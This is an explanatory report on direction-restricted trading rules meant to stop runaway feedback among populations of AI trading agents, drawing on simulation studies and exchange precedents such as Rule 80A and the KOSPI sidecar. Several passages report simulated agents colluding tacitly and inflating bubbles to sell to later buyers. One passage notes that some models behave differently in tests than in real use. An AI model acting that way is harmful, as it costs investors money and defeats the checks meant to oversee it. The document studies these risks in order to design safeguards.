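# Direction-restricted action rules for populations of autonomous AI agents

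## How similar agents create runaway feedback

A direction-restricted rule applies to a population whose members jointly move a shared quantity (the aggregate state), such as a share price, the frequency of a power grid or the length of a queue. Once the aggregate state crosses a set threshold, the rule forbids amplifying actions, which push it further from its reference level, but still allows dampening actions, which push it back. Stock exchanges have long applied partial versions of such rules to human traders. The question is whether they could also stop a runaway among AI agents, which are programs that take in information, choose an action and carry it out with little human review. These agents often operate in very large numbers and run on the same few models.

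Runaway feedback is easiest to describe in financial markets, because most of the relevant measurements come from them.

### Feedback in a falling market

At any moment a share has a bid price, the highest price a buyer will pay, and a slightly higher ask price, the lowest price a seller will accept. A big sell order uses up the buyers at the bid and then goes to buyers who offer less, so the price drops. This is price impact. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (Maitrier and Bouchaud, 2025) defines it as the fact that buyers push the price up and sellers push it down.

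Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by 1 percent, and many of its holders run programs that sell some of their holdings after a fall. Their sales lower the price further, which triggers the same programs again. This is called positive feedback because the response pushes the price in the same direction as the original change. Under negative feedback, the fall attracts buyers who now find the share cheap, and their purchases push the price back towards where it began.

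In a short sale, a trader borrows a share, sells it, and later buys one to return to the lender, profiting if the price has fallen in the meantime. Like any trade, a short sale can amplify or dampen a price movement, depending on which way the price is already going. Short sales into a falling market are amplifying actions. But *Stock Purchases and Sales*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, notes that dealers also sell short to meet a sudden rush of demand. These sales restrain a rising price.

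This feedback also occurs outside markets. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, compare it to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge, which was so violent on opening day in June 2000 that the bridge closed for more than 18 months. When the deck moved, everyone on it adjusted their footing at the same moment, so their small sideways pushes, which should cancel out when people walk at random, moved the deck further. In later tests, the engineers found that the sway grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, then sharply when ten more came on. Danielsson and Shin expect this kind of risk wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. They expect little of it where each trader is small relative to the market, or where active traders hold diverse positions.

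### Loop gain

The strength of the feedback comes down to one number, the loop gain κ: the size of the next move that agents cause for each unit of the last one. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, works it out for AI agents that manage clients' savings. An outside shock moves the price by Δp₀. The agents' response moves it by a further κΔp₀, their response to that by κ²Δp₀, and so on. If κ lies between 0 and 1 the moves shrink, and their sum is

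$$\Delta p_0\,(1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots)=\frac{\Delta p_0}{1-\kappa}$$

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original shock, a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by 5, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Most of the danger comes as the gain approaches 1, where the multiplier rises steeply and a small error in estimating κ makes a large difference to the outcome.

Kohli breaks the gain into parts:

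$$\kappa=\frac{\pi\,\varepsilon\,\lambda\,\alpha}{D}$$

Here α is the share of the market that the agents hold, π is the fraction of their wealth that follows the same selling rule, and ε is the amount they trade, per unit of that wealth, for each unit of price change. The ratio λ/D is the price change that a unit of net trading causes, so it is large when the market is thin. In an invented example, agents hold 10 percent of the market, half of their wealth follows the rule, ε is 2, and net sales worth 1 percent of the market push prices down 5 percent. Then κ is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 × 5, or 0.5, and an initial 1 percent fall grows to 2 percent. If the agents' share grows to 20 percent and nothing else changes, κ reaches 1, even though no individual agent trades more aggressively.

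The gain κ can also be negative, when agents trade against each price move. This normally steadies the price, but if κ falls below −1, each correction is larger than the move it corrects, and the price swings more and more widely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a population of shopping agents. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents all switch to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Such loops are already well known in high-frequency trading. According to the paper, what is new is the speed and scale they could reach elsewhere.

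A high gain may not show up in everyday statistics. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) analyses a simple market in which each price change is the sum of a fixed-size push and random news. The push goes in the same direction as the previous price change in a herding version, and in the opposite direction in a contrarian version. If the pushes are of equal size, the two markets have the same distribution of single-period returns and the same turnover. But their bad spells differ in length, and this difference grows without limit as the push grows relative to the news. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly finds that when institutions all adopt one model, volatility can be lower than in a diversified market under ordinary conditions but higher under extreme ones. These results come from theoretical models, not observations of real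 agent populations, but they are a reason to treat a long calm stretch as poor evidence that the gain is low.

### Why real cascades may slow down

The formula for κ assumes linear impact, meaning that the second million shares sold move the price as much as the first million. This is wrong for large orders. Institutions split a big order into many small ones, and the average impact of the whole order grows roughly with the square root of its size, so an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, checked this against the records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They found an average exponent of 0.489 across 2,299 stock samples, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of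 Market Impact* (2026) found that a square-root curve also fitted 178 days of trading in Apple shares far better than a straight line.

Impact of this shape is concave, so each extra unit of selling adds less than the one before. Kohli shows that the gain then falls as unabsorbed selling builds up. If impact follows a square root, quadrupling the unabsorbed selling halves the gain. A cascade that starts with κ above 1 can therefore subside on its own instead of growing without limit.

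This is only partly reassuring, because impact also scales with current volatility, which rises in a sell-off. If volatility doubles while the backlog quadruples, the gain returns to its original level. Kohli's robustness checks include a setting in which liquidity falls quickly under stress, and one of the three simulated economies in that setting collapsed.

Which impact law to use is also somewhat uncertain. The square-root evidence concerns single large orders, whereas a runaway consists of many agents' orders arriving together. Maitrier and Bouchaud set out to reconcile the square root for single orders with a locally linear relation between price changes and the overall imbalance of buying and selling. Patzelt and Bouchaud (2017), in *Universal scaling and nonlinearity of aggregate price impact in financial markets*, found that the aggregate relation is non-linear at every time scale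 within the day. They also found that order flow is most lopsided when a price is stuck at some level, not when it is moving fast, which makes their curve hard to apply to a crash. On balance, concave impact seems a good reason to doubt that a shock in a stock market could grow without limit, but a much weaker reason to doubt that agents could multiply it several times over.

### Why similarity matters

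If agents reacted independently, a large population would be fairly safe, because one agent's mistaken sale would tend to meet another's mistaken purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, make the point precisely. They split each agent's action into a corrective part, which responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a residual that covers everything else. If the residuals have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N agents is

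$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term vanishes as the population grows, but the second does not depend on N. To measure the second term, Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010, so roughly half of the variation was common to the models.

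The same algebra gives an effective number of independent decision-makers, meaning the number of fully independent agents whose average would vary as much as the real population's:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,\rho}$$

With ρ at zero this is just N. With any positive correlation it levels off at 1/ρ, however many agents join.

Kohli puts numbers to it for AI financial advice. One provider accounted for 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. That gives a concentration index (the sum of the squared market shares) of 0.66, on a scale where 1 means a single provider. From Ross and colleagues, Kohli takes 0.48 as the share of model-level variation that is common to all providers. The last input is personalisation: 40 percent of the variation in agents' views comes from each client's own circumstances, and 60 percent from the models. The mean correlation is then

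$$\rho=0.6\times\left[\,0.48+0.52\times0.66\,\right]\approx0.49$$

and the effective number is about 2.0. Ten agents already count as 1.8, and a million count as 2.0. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise the figure only to 3.5, because the providers' models agree with one another anyway.

The result is a little less precise than it looks, because the 40 percent is an assumption with no measurement behind it. Elsewhere in the paper, Kohli varies it from 20 to 90 percent, and over that range the same formula gives results from about 1.5 to about 12. Even so, the number of clients is a very poor guide to the number of independent decisions.

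### Shared views and synchronised automation

An effective number of two does not by itself imply runaway feedback. Agents can be alike in what they believe or in what they automatically do, and distinguishing these kinds of similarity is probably Kohli's most useful contribution.

Agents have a shared view when they all read the same news through similar models and reach the same conclusion, such as that bank shares are too expensive. Synchronised automation means that agents react automatically, and in the same way, to the market's own movements. For example, a volatility target cuts a client's holdings when measured volatility rises above a limit, and a drawdown control, in Kohli's model, halves a client's exposure once losses from the peak exceed 15 percent. Immediate execution makes these reactions more synchronised, as do clients who open the app mainly when prices are jumping.

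A shared view makes the agents' joint trade larger, which acts like a bigger initial shock, while an automatic reflex raises κ because it responds to the price change itself. In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling came from the automation, not from the concentration of models, largely because an agent that sells bank shares because of a shared view usually buys something else with the money. The agents in these simulations follow fixed rules and are not language models.

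The boundary between opinions and reactions to price is not perfectly clean. Kohli cites evidence that language models' forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts do. An opinion formed by extrapolating the last price move is also a reaction to price, so it feeds the loop much as an automatic reaction would.

Testing agents one at a time will not reveal the problem, since a volatility target is a sensible protection for each client who has one. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) state in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system does not always behave well when its components do. One of the risk patterns they describe is herding among trading agents in an electricity grid.

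The standard historical case of synchronised automation is portfolio insurance in October 1987. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that computer models set the ratio of shares to cash at each market level, so insured funds sold as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, reported that these programs covered 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares and that a 10 percent fall typically required selling over 20 percent of a portfolio. The market had fallen by about 10 percent by Friday 16 October, and insurers had completed less than 4 billion dollars of the at least 12 billion in sales that the models required. On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, and portfolio insurers accounted for over 40 percent of trading in share-index futures, excluding market makers. How much of the fall this feedback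 explains is still disputed. The CFTC (1988), the US futures regulator, held that such a cascade could explain at most a brief and limited realignment of futures and share prices, and that this realignment was a result of a general fall in values, not its cause.

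## Whether AI agents amplify shocks or absorb them

A rule against amplifying actions is useful only if AI agents amplify shocks. Programs that sell after every price fall do amplify them. But an agent can also buy a share when its price is below what it is worth and sell when the price is above, and a market full of such agents might need no rule. Three groups of researchers have put AI traders into simulated markets to see whether they amplify shocks or absorb them. Their results differ, largely because their agents reacted to different things.

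### Agents that trade on value

Ross and colleagues, who measured how correlated different language models' errors are, also had the models trade in a market with one share for 100 rounds. The share's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Each language-model agent sees the recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then buys, sells or holds. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The researchers raised the language models' share of the population from 0 to 100 percent, using one model at a time.

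For all three models, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily as that share grew. With no noise traders left, the gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smaller for models that traded harder. Gemini's orders grew by about 1.51 shares for each point of mispricing, Haiku's by 1.25 and Sonnet's by 1.15. Similarity helped here because agents that agree on a correct value push the price towards it together.

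The result depends heavily on the design, because the agents receive an estimate of the true value, while real traders have to work one out. To test what happens when the agents distrust that estimate, Ross and colleagues added eight items of market commentary to every agent's input in every round, all describing the displayed value as 25 to 30 percent too high. If the price is 100 and the displayed value is 120, an agent that believes the commentary puts the true value at 92 to 96, so it sells when it should buy.

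In this condition, the gap between price and value widened as the language models' share grew. At full participation it was five to seven times as wide as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 54 percent of Haiku's orders, 68 percent of Gemini's and 42 percent of Sonnet's pushed the price towards the true value, whereas every order did so when the models read eight items of mixed, generic commentary instead. The test is extreme, because real commentary is rarely unanimous and agents can usually check it against something, but it shows that the agents' benefit to the market depended almost entirely on the quality of what they all read.

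Across 21 pairs of models, Ross and colleagues found that the more capable a pair was, the more its errors coincided, while having the same provider made no significant difference. The pairs come from only seven models, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, firms that each upgrade to the best model available will make the population of agents more alike, even if they buy from different companies.

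### Agents that follow the trend

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave their agents no estimate of value, only the means to calculate one. They repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 with language models in place of the human subjects. Six agents forecast an asset's price over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5 percent, so the asset is worth 3/0.05, or 60. The agents know both figures. The price in each period then depends on the average of their forecasts for the next one:

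$$p_t=\frac{\bar p^{\,e}_{t+1}+3}{1.05}$$

The price is 60 if every agent forecasts 60 and 98.1 if every agent forecasts 100, so a shared error moves the price almost as far as it moves the forecasts. The small pull back towards 60 is enough to steady the market when agents extrapolate weakly. Suppose each agent forecasts by taking the last price it knows and adding g times the last change. Any gap from 60 dies out if g is below 1.05 and grows if g is higher. An agent that continues the last change in a straight line has a g of 2, because the forecast is for two periods after the last known price.

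Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, first in markets where all six agents ran on the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. Five models produced bubbles, and in some of these the price came close to 1,000, the highest forecast the experiment allowed. Four of the five models produced bubbles in every run, and the fifth, Qwen3-32B, did so in 40 percent of runs. Human subjects had produced bubbles in five of six markets. With three models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash), the price stayed at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

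Models of intermediate capability formed bubbles because they could project a trend and bet on it. The weakest models extrapolated too crudely to start a bubble, while the strongest worked out the value and stuck to it. When the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning of Qwen3-14B, which otherwise formed a bubble every time, the bubbles disappeared.

Mixed markets were much harder to predict. The researchers ran one market 50 times with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of the runs. In 12 percent of runs, the bubble came late, after a fairly calm first 25 periods.

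The models that had stuck to forecasting 60 in single-model groups also changed their behaviour when grouped with a different model. Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so cautiously and earned 320.1 points per period. Gemini-3-Flash inferred the others' forecasting method and based its own forecast on it, which earned it 535.5 points per period.

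| Market | Average periods from start of bubble to peak | Average periods for price to halve after peak |
|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.58 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.23 | 9.17 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.14 | 5.86 |

So one agent in six was enough to slow the bubble down or to sharpen it, and the agent that sharpened it earned more.

This experiment probably overstates the danger, because agents cannot trade and earn points only for accurate forecasts, which requires matching the crowd. In a real market, someone who thinks an asset is worth 60 can sell it at 600 and profit if it falls. Gemini-3-Flash also showed signs of recognising the 2008 experiment, and sometimes mentioned a pricing formula that nobody had given it. Outside the experiment too, an agent's behaviour among copies of itself seems likely to be a poor guide to its behaviour among different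 agents.

### Agents that profit from other traders' reactions

Gemini-3-Flash sharpened the bubble as a by-product of forecasting well. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes research by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on agents that build bubbles because bubbles are profitable. These agents are Q-learning programs, not language models. Each keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation, tries actions, and updates the table with the results. In the simulations, the agents play speculators who receive information about an asset's value before others do.

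A basic version of these agents learned to collude without communicating. Each traded less on its information than it would have under competition, which kept profits up for all of them. When there was little random trading in the market, the threat of retaliation sustained the collusion. If the price passed a certain point, the agents treated this as a sign of cheating and responded by trading aggressively. When there was a lot of random trading, the agents colluded because they had dropped aggressive strategies after a few bad experiences. In both cases, the price reflected less information. Agents like these do not amplify shocks, but they correct prices less than they could.

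A more advanced version, which plans ahead, does amplify shocks. According to Luohan Academy's summary of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the scheme also needs positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a wrong price but here face constraints.

Suppose the speculators learn that an asset priced at 100 is now worth 110. They all buy heavily and drive the price past 110. The positive-feedback investors see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to 120. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to 110. Goldstein (2026) describes this reversal as crash-like in a presentation of the same research. The speculators keep the profit, and the investors who bought near the top bear the loss.

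Goldstein reports the direction of this effect but not its size, and argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets because AI agents cannot tell the two apart. This is too confident, because even if the agents behave the same way in both, the scheme depends on how many positive-feedback investors there are and how tightly the arbitrageurs are constrained, and researchers choose those conditions in an experiment. For more general AI models, the premise is also doubtful, because Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites evidence that some behave differently in tests than in real use.

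### What decides between the two

Most of the disagreement between these studies disappears once the agents' reactions are separated. Take the price rule from Ross and colleagues' simulation, in which the price moves by δ for each share of average net buying per agent, and add a reaction to the trend:

$$P_t-P_{t-1}=\delta\left[\lambda\,(V+e-P_{t-1})+\gamma\,(P_{t-1}-P_{t-2})\right]$$

Suppose an asset's true value is V and all agents share the same error e, so they estimate its value at V+e. The average agent trades λ shares for each point of difference between this estimate and the price, and γ shares for each point of the last price change. Each share the average agent trades moves the price by δ points, so the loop gain κ, the feedback from one price change to the next, is δγ. The price settles only if κ is below 1 and δλ is below 2(1+κ), and it settles at V+e.

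A shared error therefore moves the price to the wrong level and leaves it there, which matches what Ross and colleagues found with false commentary. This is Kohli's distinction between shared views and automatic reactions. A shared view can produce a wrong price, which can be costly, but a runaway price comes from agents reacting to the trend. In this model, other agents cannot offset a κ of 1 or more, however hard they trade on value. Replacing trend-followers with value traders helps because it lowers the average γ.

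News can lead agents to amplify shocks or absorb them. An agent that reacts to an earnings report revises its estimate of V and then stops reacting, but one that reacts to a headline about falling prices is indirectly following the trend.

In a thin market δ is large, and because δ multiplies both reactions, even correct trading on value can overshoot. With no trend-followers and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's λ of 1.51, the swings would widen once δ passed about 1.3, unless the agents' cash and holdings limited their trading first.

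The speed of the rounds does not change these thresholds, but it affects whether human investors can help absorb the shock. With a κ of 0.8, the first ten rounds account for 89 percent of the total move. That gives human investors two working weeks to notice that the share is cheap if each round takes a day, but ten seconds if each round takes a second.

### What regulators expect and what firms do now

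The Bank of England has been the most explicit of the regulators about this risk. Sarah Breeden said in June 2026 that agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. She asked whether markets with such agents need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also suggested writing public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank of England is running simulations with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

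Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall raised the possibility of deliberate amplification. "Neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock," Hall said (Reuters, 2024). Dou, Goldstein and Ji's planning agents later did something close to this in simulation. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall's tone was more urgent. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Financial Policy Committee's own assessment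 that month covered similar ground (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

These warnings are about a possible future. Breeden accepts that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure covers every kind of task, not just trading. In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, because firms intended to deploy more advanced AI.

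Similar behaviour could reach markets sooner through advice. Saxena and colleagues cite a Lloyds Banking Group report finding that 56 percent of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Among AI users, 37 percent used it for investment research and recommendations. People who ask the same few models before placing their own orders can make similar trades, although they act more slowly than autonomous agents and can ignore the advice.

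On this evidence, AI traders could plausibly drive a runaway, though nobody has yet shown one in a real market. The case for preparing a rule is that adoption could change quickly and a calm market gives little warning.

### Blocking amplifiers without disabling correctors

A market-wide halt like the one Breeden mentions would stop the agents driving a crash, but also the agents whose buying would end it. A direction-restricted rule avoids this by still allowing trades that dampen the crash. However, it may also block trades that move the price away from its recent level but towards its true value.

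In Ross and colleagues' simulation, when a share's value jumps from 100 to 120, the agents correct the price by buying as it rises. A rule that forbids buying once the price is 10 percent above a reference level of 100 would hold the price at 110 by stopping the agents that were correcting it. If false commentary had instead led the same agents to sell a share that was really worth 100, the same rule, applied to selling, would have stopped them at 90 and limited the damage. A rule based only on price would restrict trading in both cases, whether the agents were correcting the price or distorting it.

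Approving some agents as safe and restricting the rest would not work either. Gemini-3-Flash would have passed any test in which it traded only with copies of itself, but when it traded with other agents, it made their bubbles sharper. The restriction has to apply to each action when an agent takes it.

A rule of this kind looks more promising against the scheme that Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe. The speculators profit only if positive-feedback investors keep buying after the price has passed the asset's value. If the rule stopped those purchases, the speculators would have far fewer buyers to sell to and less reason to inflate the price. But the threshold would have to be close enough to the true value to take effect before most of those investors have bought, and a threshold that close would also interrupt many justified price changes.

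## What a direction-restricted rule is

A direction-restricted rule has five parts: the population it covers, the aggregate state it depends on, a threshold with a condition for release, a test that sorts actions by direction, and the actions it still permits. Two stock-exchange rules show how the parts fit together.

Rule 80A of the New York Stock Exchange covered index arbitrage, in which a trader buys shares and sells index futures (contracts that fix a price now for a later date), or does the reverse, because the two prices have drifted apart. *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999), issued by the exchange's regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the rule as it stood in 1998. The exchange moved to abolish the rule in 2007 (Federal Register, 2007).

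South Korea still has a rule of this type, the sidecar, for shares in its main index, the KOSPI. It covers program trading, which the Korea Exchange's *Program trading* defines as index arbitrage plus any trade by one person in more than 15 KOSPI stocks at once. The exchange applied the sidecar for the second session in a row on 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

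| Part | Rule 80A in 1998 | KOSPI sidecar in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Index arbitrageurs in S&P 500 shares | Program traders in KOSPI shares |
| Aggregate state | Dow Jones index | Price of KOSPI 200 futures |
| Threshold and release | On at 50 points from the previous close, off at 25 | On after one minute at 5 percent or more from the previous close, off after five minutes |
| Direction test | Buying amplifies a rise, selling amplifies a fall | The same |
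| Actions still permitted | Dampening orders, and amplifying ones at prices that do not extend the move | Dampening program orders, and all orders from everyone else |

A threshold can go out of date. The New York exchange set a threshold of 50 points in 1990, and share prices then rose so much that the restriction was triggered 366 times in 1998. The 2 percent threshold that replaced it would have triggered the restriction only 42 times that year.

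The release condition also matters. Because Rule 80A switched off at 25 points, small movements around the 50-point mark could not turn it on and off repeatedly. A timed release is cruder. The Korean restriction ends after five minutes even if prices are still falling, whereas the current US restriction on short sales lasts for the rest of the day and all of the next, even if the price recovers. *Short Circuit* (2010), by the investment firm D. E. Shaw, gives the example of a share that falls 10 percent and then rebounds 5 percent on the same day. Short sellers remain restricted even though the share is no longer falling.

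### The direction test

Let x be the aggregate state and r its reference level. The rule takes effect when the distance |x − r| reaches a threshold, and ends when the distance has shrunk to a lower one. For any action a, let m(a) be its expected effect on x, compared with the agent doing nothing. While the rule is in effect, it permits a only if

$$|x+m(a)-r|\;\le\;|x-r|$$

Suppose a share's reference level is 100 and its price has fallen to 90. A sale that would lower the price to 89.9 fails the test. A purchase that would raise it to 90.1 passes, and so does any action that leaves the price unchanged. A purchase large enough to raise the price to 115 fails, because 115 is further from 100 than 90 is. Small agents cannot move the price that far, so for them only the sign of m(a) matters.

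Engineers use a similar condition in safety filters, which override a machine's controls when it is about to leave a set of safe states. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), motion at the edge of the safe set must point inwards or run along the edge. A safety filter acts on the whole system's controls and is meant to guarantee that the system stays inside the set, whereas a direction-restricted rule acts only on the agents it covers, so news or other traders can still push the price further out.

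The rule tests each action separately, but the price depends on their total effect. If the effects are additive, covered agents that each avoid pushing the price down also avoid it as a group. But they can still push it up too far. Starting from 90, a thousand agents that each raise the price by 0.05 would take it to 140, even though every purchase passes the test. This overcorrection occurs when the loop gain κ is below −1, and preventing it requires a limit on size as well as direction.

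Real effects do not add up exactly. Under the square-root law, for example, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. This matters little for the test, which depends only on the sign of the effect. It is enough that a purchase raises the price by some amount, whatever the other agents do.

In some systems, even the sign of an action's effect depends on what other agents do at the same moment. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) designs each agent's filter for the worst actions all the others could take. This keeps the system safe whatever the others choose, but gives each agent less freedom. In a market, the same approach would probably block many trades that would have helped.

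### Ban, passive-only or duty to act

The KOSPI sidecar bans amplifying orders from the covered traders outright for five minutes. A milder version allows amplifying actions only in passive form, meaning the agent may post an offer but must wait for someone else to accept it.

Under Rule 201, the current US uptick rule, once a share has fallen 10 percent from the previous close, short sales may take place only above the highest bid, according to the rule's text in the eCFR's *Circuit breaker*. If the best bid is 10.00 dollars, a short seller may offer shares at 10.01 but may not sell to the bidder at 10.00. Such sales cannot drive the price down through the waiting bids, but they can slow a recovery by meeting demand that would otherwise have raised the price. A passive sale in a falling market therefore fails the formal test. A passive-only rule like this one allows it so that more sellers,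 and so more trading, stay in the market.

The strictest version requires dampening actions. The New York Stock Exchange once required them of its specialists, the dealers it assigned to particular shares. SEC (2006) explains that a specialist who cut a holding by selling at falling prices had to return as a buyer if the next trades looked likely to push the price lower. A 2006 revision loosened many of the specialists' restrictions but required immediate re-entry after trades of at least 10,000 shares or $200,000 that also took up more than half of the published bid or offer.

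A duty to act seems suitable only for a few designated agents. Buying in a crash requires spare capital and a tolerance for losing it, and a program that manages someone's savings should have neither. A duty also makes mistakes worse, because if the direction test gives the wrong answer, all the agents act in the wrong direction, whereas under a ban they would only stay idle.

### How it differs from other safeguards

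| Safeguard | What it limits | Dampening actions in a falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Direction-restricted rule | Amplifying actions by covered agents | Continue |
| Trading pause | All trading | Stop |
| Price band | The prices at which trades may take place | Continue inside the band, as do amplifying ones |
| Rate or participation limit | The speed or size of orders | Shrink as much as amplifying ones |
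| Kill switch | Everything that particular agents do | Stop for those agents |
| Stop-loss | One client's loss, by selling when it reaches a set size | Continue, but the stop-loss adds amplifying sales |

Some rules act like direction-restricted rules only part of the time. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, describes a Hong Kong mechanism that confines a fast-moving share to a price band for five minutes. Traders can sell as much as they like in the middle of the band, but at its lower edge the mechanism acts much like a direction-restricted rule, because nobody can sell at a lower price and anyone can still buy.

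A limit on order flow can also be made directional. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a hard cap on the combined orders of trading agents that share a model, along with a kill switch for synchronised action. If the cap counts purchases and sales together, it will block buyers in a crash. A cap on net selling would still allow buying and differ from a direction-restricted rule mainly by allowing some selling before it took effect.

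### Trades with a protective purpose

Many amplifying trades have a sensible purpose. Suppose an index arbitrageur holds shares as a hedge against futures it sold earlier. To close the position, it buys back the futures and sells the shares. If share prices are already falling, the sale pushes them down further, as any other sale would, so it fails the test.

Exempting sales that reduce risk can undermine a rule meant to prevent runaway feedback. The 2006 revision made this exemption for specialists, who could cut their holdings at any price if the trade was reasonably necessary. The SEC reasoned that a dealer who is selling off a holding has little incentive to force its price down. This makes sense as a safeguard against manipulation, but runaway feedback can occur even when nobody wants a lower price. The portfolio insurers of 1987 were reducing risk, so exempting such sales would have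 left out the selling that a rule needed to restrict.

Exemptions based on purpose also tend to let through much of the activity a rule restricts. In *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, which introduced Rule 201, the SEC refused to exempt options dealers, who sell shares short to hedge the options they trade. It accepted that some hedges would be delayed and that options might become more expensive to trade, but expected the restriction to apply to few shares at a time. It also cited Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2009), who studied a 2008 ban on short selling that exempted market makers. Short sales still made up 7.72 percent of trading in the banned shares, against 19.32 percent in comparable shares without the ban.

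Market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, are a harder case. In a falling market their bids dampen the fall, while their offers to sell are passive. If a rule banned passive selling too, they could not resell what they had just bought and would presumably bid for less. Rule 201 largely avoids this problem because equity market makers normally sell at their own offer price, which is above the best bid.

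Withdrawing its bids is the more dangerous thing a market maker can do. No sale takes place, but the next seller moves the price further because fewer buyers are waiting. In Kohli's formula, this raises λ/D and therefore κ. *CrashGym* (2026), a simulated market for testing language-model agents in crashes, treats this withdrawal as a source of amplification separate from forced selling. Withdrawing bids is hard to judge with a direction test because it magnifies later sales instead of moving the price much itself. A ban on amplifying trades would not cover it, and only a duty to keep bidding would address it directly.

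A stop-loss protects one client by selling after a fall, but the sale amplifies the fall for everyone else. The test therefore blocks the sale once the price is past the threshold, and the client bears any further loss. The New York exchange faced this conflict in another part of Rule 80A, which covered stop orders, or orders that trigger a trade when the price reaches a set level. After a 12-point fall in S&P 500 futures, the exchange refused certain new stop orders for the rest of the day, but it still accepted stop orders of up to 2,099 shares from individual investors.

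That exception was reasonable for people who chose their own selling points. It would be a serious gap in a rule for AI agents, since a million small accounts with the same stop-loss can sell as much as a few large funds. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which simulates populations of language-model traders, recommends that an agent stop trading when it reaches its loss limit, instead of selling. The stop-loss then acts as a kill switch for that agent. This prevents a sale that would push the price down further, but the client still holds the falling shares.

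### Linked markets

An action can dampen price movements in one market while amplifying them in another. If index futures fall below the value of the underlying shares, an arbitrageur buys the futures and sells the shares. The trade supports the futures price and lowers share prices, so whether it is dampening or amplifying depends on which price the rule uses as the aggregate state. If the aggregate state is the gap between the two prices, the trade is dampening because it narrows the gap.

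The Korean sidecar favours the share market, since its purpose is to stop sharp moves in futures from spreading to shares through program trading. The drawback is that prices in the two markets can diverge. When the SEC approved the 1999 changes to Rule 80A, it questioned whether restricting index arbitrage still made sense, because this trading keeps share and futures prices aligned. In other rules, the SEC has made exceptions for trades that close a price gap. Rule 201, for instance, exempts a short sale that profits from a higher price in the US than abroad, provided the seller can immediately buy the share back in the foreign market.

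A rule could use a weighted combination of several prices, but the weights would then determine which trades counted as amplifying. The weights can't be chosen on technical grounds alone, because choosing them means deciding which markets to protect when doing so harms others.

### True bad news

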